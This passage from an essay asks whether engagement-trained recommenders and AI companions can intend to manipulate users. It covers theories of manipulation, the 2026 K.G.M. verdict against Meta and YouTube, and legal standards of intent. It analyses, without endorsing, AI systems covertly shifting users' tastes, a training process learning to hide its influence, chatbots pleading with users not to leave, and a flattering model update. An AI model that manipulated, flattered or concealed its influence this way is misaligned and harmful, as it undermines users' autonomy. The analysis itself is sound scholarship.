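Removing intent doesn't fully solve the measurement problem either. Graff objects to Pepp and colleagues' condition because nobody can usually explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. An experiment could sometimes supply the explanation without anyone having to interpret the network. In the example, if angry clips never converted anyone, users would click them only a fifth of the time, so always showing them would earn 6 clicks over 30 steps, compared with 15 for comedy. The trained recommender would show comedy instead. That change would show that conversion explains the angry clips, but the comparison, like the earlier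 test for exploitation, is practical only in a simulation.

### Whether the policy or the learning process holds the aim

The behavioural reading leads to the same conclusion here as for the two-day feed. If angry clips converted nobody, the frozen policy would keep showing them, but the learning process would have produced a policy that showed comedy instead.

A second version of the test guarantees the result instead of removing it, by assuming that users convert at the same pace whatever they watch. The learning process would then produce a policy that starts with comedy, because new users click on comedy more often than on angry clips, which would no longer speed up conversion. The frozen policy would still start with angry clips. Again, only the learning process adapts, which suggests that any aim to convert users belongs to that process.

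The difference is less clear for a policy that responds to clicks. If the feed could immediately detect who had converted, the best policy would show unconverted users angry clips for the first 22 steps and comedy for the last eight, when too little time remained for conversion to be worthwhile. Once frozen, the policy would follow the same schedule with people who could never convert, switching to comedy only because time was running out and not because it had detected that conversion was impossible. A policy trained on many kinds of users might learn to stop showing angry clips to resistant users early, and it would then adapt a little even when frozen.

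Retraining blurs the distinction further. On a platform that retrains its feed every night, each policy stays fixed for only a day. But someone who uses the feed for months encounters a series of policies, which adapts to whether changing what users want increases engagement. This is a reason to treat the learning process as part of what influences the user, rather than as a past event that explains the policy.

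But adapting may not be enough for having an aim. Some orchids look like female insects, and males that try to mate with them spread the pollen. If insects had responded differently, natural selection would have produced different flowers, yet most people would not say that natural selection aims to trick insects. Anyone who uses the behavioural reading must either accept that natural selection has this aim or add a requirement, such as that the system represent the result. Adding that requirement leads back to the belief-based reading, on which a feed that doesn't represent users' tastes cannot intend to change them. Graff thinks opposition to harmful influence online should not rest on the claim that algorithms have intentions, because that claim is too controversial.

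Even if the process does have an aim, it may be the wrong aim for a particular account:

| Account | The frozen policy | The learning process, on the behavioural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Has no aim to hide its influence | Qualifies only if it would have produced a different policy had hiding not paid |
| Noggle (1996) | Has no view of what users should want | Has no such view either |
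| Baron | Has no aim | Has an aim, but may not be capable of recklessness |
| Klenk | Has no aim | Aims at clicks and disregards users' reasons, so it qualifies |
| Pepp and colleagues | Meets their condition without an aim | Need not have an aim, because the policy already meets the condition |

The first row is the least obvious. In the example, users never notice that their tastes are changing, so hiding the change doesn't affect the number of clicks. Suppose instead that users who noticed a sudden change left the platform. Training would then favour policies that change tastes slowly enough that users don't notice. On the behavioural reading, the process would be hiding its influence on purpose, even though nothing in it represented secrecy.

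Klenk's account applies to the process if the process is the influencer and the policy is its method, much as a person can influence someone through a letter. Noggle's account does not apply, because adapting to clicks does not give the process an opinion about what is good for users. The behavioural reading can therefore attribute to the process an aim to change people, but not the insincerity Noggle considers essential.

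### Calling the shifts wrong but not manipulative

Several of these philosophers allow that influence can be wrong without being manipulation. Noggle discusses a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fears. Since the racist believes the fears are justified, this is not manipulation, but it may be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to hold racist views.

Graff applies this idea to social media and takes no position on whether to call the influence manipulation. Graff holds that if online influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk, and whoever exerts it could have refrained, it is a form of negligence and is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. People have autonomy in this sense when they can act on genuine reasons and those reasons fit their broader commitments and plans.

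This position has the advantage of covering side effects. Some simulated recommenders were myopic and changed users' tastes without gaining from the change. Pepp and colleagues' condition excludes such a feed, but it can still put autonomy at risk. A standard based on risk also allows action before anyone has shown that a particular user changed.

The second part of Graff's account of autonomy is hard to apply to slow changes in taste. Someone who spends a year watching angry clips may join a campaign, make friends there and arrange their life around politics. The clips now fit their commitments well. The feed seems to undermine their autonomy only if an observer judges it by their earlier commitments or objects to how the change came about. The same difficulty arose with Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories. Graff claims to offer only features that should prompt further investigation,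 not clear-cut criteria.

Dropping the word "manipulation" also has drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that calling an act manipulative usually expresses moral disapproval, and that many people think manipulation invalidates consent. A user whose wants the feed has changed may happily agree to keep using it. If the feed manipulated them, critics have a familiar reason to discount that agreement, but if the change resulted only from negligence, they need another. The encyclopedia reports that Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes a right against manipulation and applies it to artificial intelligence. A narrow definition of manipulation could leave this user outside such a right, however badly the feed had affected them.

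Some computer scientists use "manipulation" more broadly. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. They say it can emerge from the way a system works, without a malicious instruction. Their experiment does not test this, because they gave the model its harmful objective. Whether the feed counts under their definition depends partly on what its users know. Many people are aware that platforms try to hold their attention but not that their tastes are changing.

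Something can also harm people without wronging them, as a landslide does, and a change in taste that nobody could have predicted might do the same. On Graff's account, harmful influence wrongs someone only if the risk was predictable and the influencer could have refrained. The trained policy cannot refrain, because it has no way to choose against its training. So if the feed wrongs its users on this account, the wrong must have been done by the people or company that trained it or kept it running.

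## Whether a developer's choice of an engagement objective supplies the intent

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. It was the first American case about social media addiction to reach a jury. The jurors judged the companies that built and ran the apps, so they didn't need to decide whether the software had an aim.

### The Los Angeles verdict

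The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than particular posts. According to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, they objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, and recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold the user's attention. They took this approach to avoid Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

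K.G.M. also relied on the companies' internal documents. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children in these documents, and that other evidence showed the companies deliberately designed the products to hook young users. In assessing intent, a target for time spent is evidence of what a company wanted, whereas discussions of addiction are evidence that it knew about the effects.

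YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, and both YouTube and Meta repeatedly raised Section 230 during the trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

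The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% to YouTube ($0.9 million). It then set punitive damages at the same two amounts. Jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on compensation and how to divide it, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper. A civil verdict in California requires nine of twelve jurors.

The findings required different states of mind:

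| Finding | What K.G.M. had to prove about the company | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | It did not take reasonable care, whatever it was thinking | More likely than not |
| Negligent failure to warn | It knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise | More likely than not |
| Grounds for punitive damages | It acted with malice, oppression or fraud | Clear and convincing evidence |

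Under California's Civil Code, a company acts with malice if it intends to injure the plaintiff, or if its conduct is despicable and shows a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Oppression also requires conscious disregard, together with cruel and unjust hardship. Fraud requires an intentional deception or concealment meant to cause injury or deprive someone of property or legal rights.

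The jury's *Verdict Form* put malice, oppression and fraud into a single question for each company, so the jurors' yes for both doesn't show which of the three they found. Judge Carolyn Kuhl later ruled that there was substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of minors, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from lawyers on K.G.M.'s side. She also said the evidence suggested that Google's YouTube had put profits ahead of minors' safety. Neither finding requires that a company wanted to hurt anyone.

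Some accounts of the verdict go further. Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026) says the jury found that the companies "knowingly designed dangerous products". But jurors could have found negligence and awarded the same compensation without deciding that anyone knew of the danger. Evidence of knowledge mattered most for punitive damages.

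The case also did not decide whether the apps or their recommenders changed K.G.M.'s preferences. The harm at issue was to her mental health, and someone can use an app compulsively while wishing to stop. The verdict does show how a court can assign fault for designs meant to increase engagement.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. The next Los Angeles trial was to be about two teenagers, Kadence and Shawna. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with them on confidential terms. As a result, no second Los Angeles jury has tested the first jury's reasoning.

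Cases brought by states have ended in much larger sums. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for deceiving consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 other states and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. Meta denied the states' allegations. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that Meta's promised changes include letting young users choose a feed without personalised targeting. That remedy would reduce a feed's ability to change a teenager's tastes, whether or not Meta intended to change them.

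### From intending engagement to intending the change

A developer who trains a system for engagement certainly intends engagement. One argument extends that intent to the change in users:

1. The developer intends to raise engagement.
2. The system raises engagement partly by changing what users want.
3. Therefore, the developer intends to change what users want.

A developer who intends to deploy a model that changes users does not necessarily intend to change them, because people intend things under some descriptions and not others. Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not intend to marry his mother. Likewise, the developer may intend to deploy a particular model without knowing that it works by changing users.

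One way to repair the argument is to add that whoever intends an end also intends the means. This is plausible when the person chose the means. A burglar who breaks a window to get into a house intends to break it. But a developer who chooses an engagement objective leaves the means to training, more like a manager who tells a salesperson to win a contract by any method. If the salesperson pays a bribe, the manager may deserve blame for the instruction, but it would be odd to say that the manager intended a bribe they never thought of.

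The missing premise is therefore about the developer's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, sets out four levels of fault. They do not govern civil claims in California, but they make the differences clear:

| Level | Applied to a harmful preference shift |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer wants to cause it |
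| Knowledge | The developer is practically certain that the model will cause it |
| Recklessness | The developer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it |
| Negligence | The developer should have been aware of such a risk but was not |

Baron's manipulator, who is reckless about how to reach an end, would belong in the third row. A developer who has read about feeds that change what their users want, suspects that the company's own feed does the same, and releases it without checking would also be reckless.

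Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, often uses "intent" for both of the first two levels. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people intend a result if they act in order to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. That definition could make a developer's intent very easy to prove. If a feed with a million users harms one in 10,000, it will harm about 100 people on average, and it is practically certain to harm at least one. But by the same reasoning, a carmaker would intentionally kill everyone who later dies in its cars. The *Restatement*'s commentary therefore suggests limiting the substantial-certainty test to cases where the victim is a particular person or someone in a small, localised group. That limit would exclude most users of a feed.

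### Three developers and one feed

Three developers, Ines, Marcus and Petra, each run a company that deploys the feed described earlier. That feed shows angry clips to comedy fans and gets more clicks over 30 steps than a feed that shows only comedy.

Ines picks a feed because it gets more clicks, and nobody at her company asks why it does. Marcus does the same, but an analyst later shows him that comedy fans are turning into fans of angry clips and that the extra clicks come from those users. He keeps the feed because it gets more clicks. Petra tells her engineers from the start to turn comedy fans into fans of angry clips because those users click more.

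Petra intends the shift as a means to clicks, even if she doesn't care about anyone's taste for its own sake. Ines does not intend the shift, but she is negligent if it is harmful and a careful company would have looked for it. She may be blameless if no reasonable test would have found it.

Marcus is the difficult case. He knows about the shift, which is enough for intent under the *Restatement*'s broad definition if we set aside the limit on large groups. He would also meet Ashton's fourth condition for direct intent, because he could foresee that an available alternative, the comedy feed, was less likely to cause the shift. But many philosophers distinguish between results a person intends and those the person merely foresees.

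Their usual example concerns two bomber pilots. One bombs a city to kill civilians and so weaken the enemy's will to fight. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explains the difference by how each pilot plans. If the civilians moved away, the first pilot would have to look for another way to kill them, while the second would still bomb the factory as planned.

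Marcus does not fit either pilot exactly. If the angry clips stopped converting people, comedy would earn more clicks, and he would have no reason to keep the feed. His plan therefore depends on the conversion, just as the first pilot's plan depends on the deaths. But if the conversion stopped, Marcus would look for another source of clicks rather than another way to convert people.

Marcus's response to a fix would reveal more about his intent. Suppose an engineer offers a filter that prevents the conversion, and Marcus rejects it because clicks would fall. He would then be acting to preserve the conversion, which is much closer to intending it. Rejecting the filter only because it made the app slow would be weaker evidence of intent.

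The distinction also depends on where the extra engagement comes from. Suppose a redesign raises clicks by loading videos faster. For unrelated reasons, it also gives users a taste for angry clips, which doesn't affect how often they click. Marcus could know about the new taste and keep the redesign, but the taste would be a side effect. Telling these cases apart requires knowing both that users' tastes shifted and whether the shift raised engagement. None of the live-feed experiments described earlier measured the shift's effect on engagement, so a real company in Marcus's position may not know whether it is relying on the shift.

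None of this settles whether Marcus or even Petra would owe damages. A change in taste is not by itself a recognised injury. Punitive damages in California would also require conscious disregard of someone's rights or safety. A company can know that its feed changes users without knowing that the change is bad for them, and Petra may sincerely believe that angry clips are harmless fun.

### Whether selection by A/B test endorses the means

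Companies seldom make a single decision like Ines's. They run repeated tests and keep the versions that perform best. Someone could argue that a company which keeps choosing models that change its users has endorsed the change, whatever its engineers were thinking.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a property from selection *of* the things that have it. He described a toy that sorts balls by letting only the smallest ones fall through its holes. All the smallest balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects *for* smallness, because a ball gets through by being small, and the selection *of* green balls is a by-product.

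An A/B test selects for engagement. If preference shifts cause the engagement, the test also selects for preference shifts in Sober's sense, because the shifts help a model win. This causal fact holds equally for Ines's company and Petra's. It explains why a model that changes its users spreads through a company's products, but it does not show what anyone intended.

Agency law has a closer parallel to endorsement, called ratification. A person can become responsible for something that another did on their behalf by approving it afterwards. The approval normally counts only if the person knew the important facts, but it can also count if they knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and approved without doing so. These conditions are a sensible test of when a company has endorsed what its model does, even though a trained model is not a legal agent.

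On that test, repetition matters because it gives the company more chances to notice. In the example, the click rate on angry clips rises from 20% at the first step to about 87% at the thirtieth, and about 96% of the comedy fans have converted by the end. Ines could see from her ordinary click records that something had happened. After several such releases, it would begin to look as if she had chosen not to know. A real shift would probably be smaller and slower, and so harder to notice in the records.

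A company's choice is better evidence of endorsement when the test results show the downside as well as the gain. Suppose version X keeps 40.4% of users for a month, and 12% of those users say they wish they used the app less. Version Y keeps 40.0%, and 8% say so. If managers see both results and choose X, they have accepted a larger share of users who wish they used the app less in exchange for 0.4 percentage points of retention. If they see only retention, they have endorsed only higher retention. The published account of Meta's chatbot releases resembles the second case, because its metrics cover engagement but not what users came to want.

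A company's response to learning of a problem is also evidence of its intent. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' unease, but withdrew it within days of seeing how flattering it was. OpenAI may have been careless before the release, but the withdrawal is evidence that it did not endorse the flattery once it saw it.

Automation makes individual choices harder to identify. For example, the engineers behind YouTube's largely automated model search approve the search procedure, and may never learn that a candidate model won because of its effect on viewers. If anyone is at fault for such a result, the fault probably lies in what the engineers chose to measure.

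### Holding AI to objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions, at least as the law understands them, but can cause the kinds of harm for which liability often requires intent. If courts insisted on finding intent, companies could reduce their liability by replacing employees with software.

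Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects and do not depend on anyone's actual thoughts. The law could presume that an AI system intends the reasonably foreseeable results of what it does, or it could require the system to behave with reasonable care, or with greater care in sensitive settings. The people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin compare them to employers, who should not owe the public less care because they delegated a task to a program instead of a person.

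Comparing a chatbot to a human employee works well for a companion app that begs a user not to leave. A court can imagine a paid companion who pleads with a lonely client at the end of every visit, and ask whether a careful employer would allow it. The court does not need to know whether the chatbot wants anything or why it learned to plead. Several state chatbot laws already take this approach, including Washington's duty to take reasonable measures and Connecticut's rule about foreseeable interactions.

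Objective standards also give companies more reason to do research. When liability depends on actual knowledge, a study of harm can become evidence against the company that paid for it. The states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications, according to the advocacy group EPIC. Bansal quotes Sarah Gardner, a long-time critic of Snap, who believes the company settled because it feared what its internal documents would reveal. The settlement is confidential and her explanation is a guess, but the incentive to avoid such research is real. If punitive damages depend on what Ines and Marcus each knew, Ines is safer than Marcus. A rule based on what a careful company *would* have known gives Ines a reason to check for harm.

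The approach is weaker for slow changes in taste, because it needs a standard of care and there is no agreed one. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a month-long study of users' preferences costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing $10 million of harm. The expected benefit is $500,000, so a company that skips the study is negligent under the formula. But someone has to estimate the harm first, and the formula doesn't specify which tastes to measure it by. The loss may be large by the comedy fans' original tastes and zero by the tastes they end up with.

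Presuming that a system intends its foreseeable results would also fail to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Every recommender foreseeably changes some people's tastes, even a myopic one that gains nothing from the change, and a good maths tutor foreseeably makes students like maths. The presumption would treat all of them as intending those changes, so a court would need some other way to decide which influence is acceptable.

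Critics can also object that objective standards ignore a moral difference. Ines and Petra deploy the same feed and cause the same harm, but most people would blame Petra more. California law reflects this difference by basing compensation on reasonable care and reserving punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. This suggests using objective standards to decide whether a company must pay for harm or change its product, and considering intent when deciding whether to punish it. Ayres and Balkin's argument about software without intentions does not rule out considering intent, because companies employ people who have intentions.

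### Behaviour that nobody at the company wrote

An AI companion that pleads with users not to leave may have learned this from novels. Suppose the base model a company licensed pleads in 5% of farewells, and the rate is still 5% after the company's own engagement training. The engagement objective did not produce the pleading, so choosing that objective cannot by itself supply an intent to plead. If the rate had risen from 5% to 20%, the objective would better explain most of the pleading, though the company might still not have known about it.

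Where the behaviour came from matters less once the company knows about it. A company that learns its chatbot pleads with users, and leaves it alone because the conversations are longer, is in the same position as Marcus, even if the first pleading line came from a nineteenth-century romance. The origin would matter even less under an objective standard, where the question would be whether a careful company would have tested how the chatbot responds to farewells before release, which takes little effort.

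When a user writes a character for a companion app, that user's intent might matter too. Someone who creates a possessive boyfriend may want him to beg because begging is part of the story. Another user who finds the character through the app's recommendations may not want the begging. The author intended the fiction, the model wrote the words, and the company decided how widely to promote the character, perhaps without anyone there having read it.

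American law may treat these contributions differently because of Section 230. In the Los Angeles case, Kuhl ruled that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices, and the court repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Design is fairly easy to separate from content in the case of autoplay, which starts the next video whatever the video is. The two are harder to separate in a feed that changes tastes, since the change depends on which clips the feed shows. A lawyer could hardly explain how comedy fans became fans of angry clips without mentioning that the clips were angry. Meta's argument that K.G.M. was addicted to content rather than the platform would therefore be stronger in a case about preference shifts than in one about infinite scrolling. Meta said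 it expects to win on Section 230 and free speech on appeal, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. A win on Section 230 would make claims about recommenders harder to bring, whatever the companies intended.

Chatbots are different because the company's own model generates the reply. A user's description of a character may still shape that reply, and courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects a company in that situation.

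The last difficulty is that knowledge in a large company is spread across many employees. Suppose an analyst at Marcus's company knows that comedy fans' tastes are changing, a product manager knows that those users now click more, and an executive approves the feed after seeing only the total number of clicks. Together they have all the information Marcus had, but none of them has concluded that the company is profiting from a change in its users' tastes.

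Courts have sometimes combined what different employees know, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge is the sum of its employees' knowledge. This is reasonable for facts the company had a duty to collect and report, but it is a poor way to establish purpose, because employees can together know all the relevant facts without ever having shared a plan.

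California is stricter about punitive damages. A plaintiff can win them against a corporation for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the wrong, or knew in advance that the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the danger. The analyst's report would therefore matter much more if it reached the executive. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a California appeals court made this requirement easier to meet, saying that a corporation could not use layers of committees to avoid punitive damages if the evidence clearly implied that people with authority had acted with conscious disregard. The US Supreme Court later vacated that judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration of the size of the award.

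Negligence avoids much of this problem because it does not require any single employee to know everything. A jury could decide that a careful company would have sent the analyst's findings to the executive before the release, even if all three employees were honest and none of them wanted users to change.
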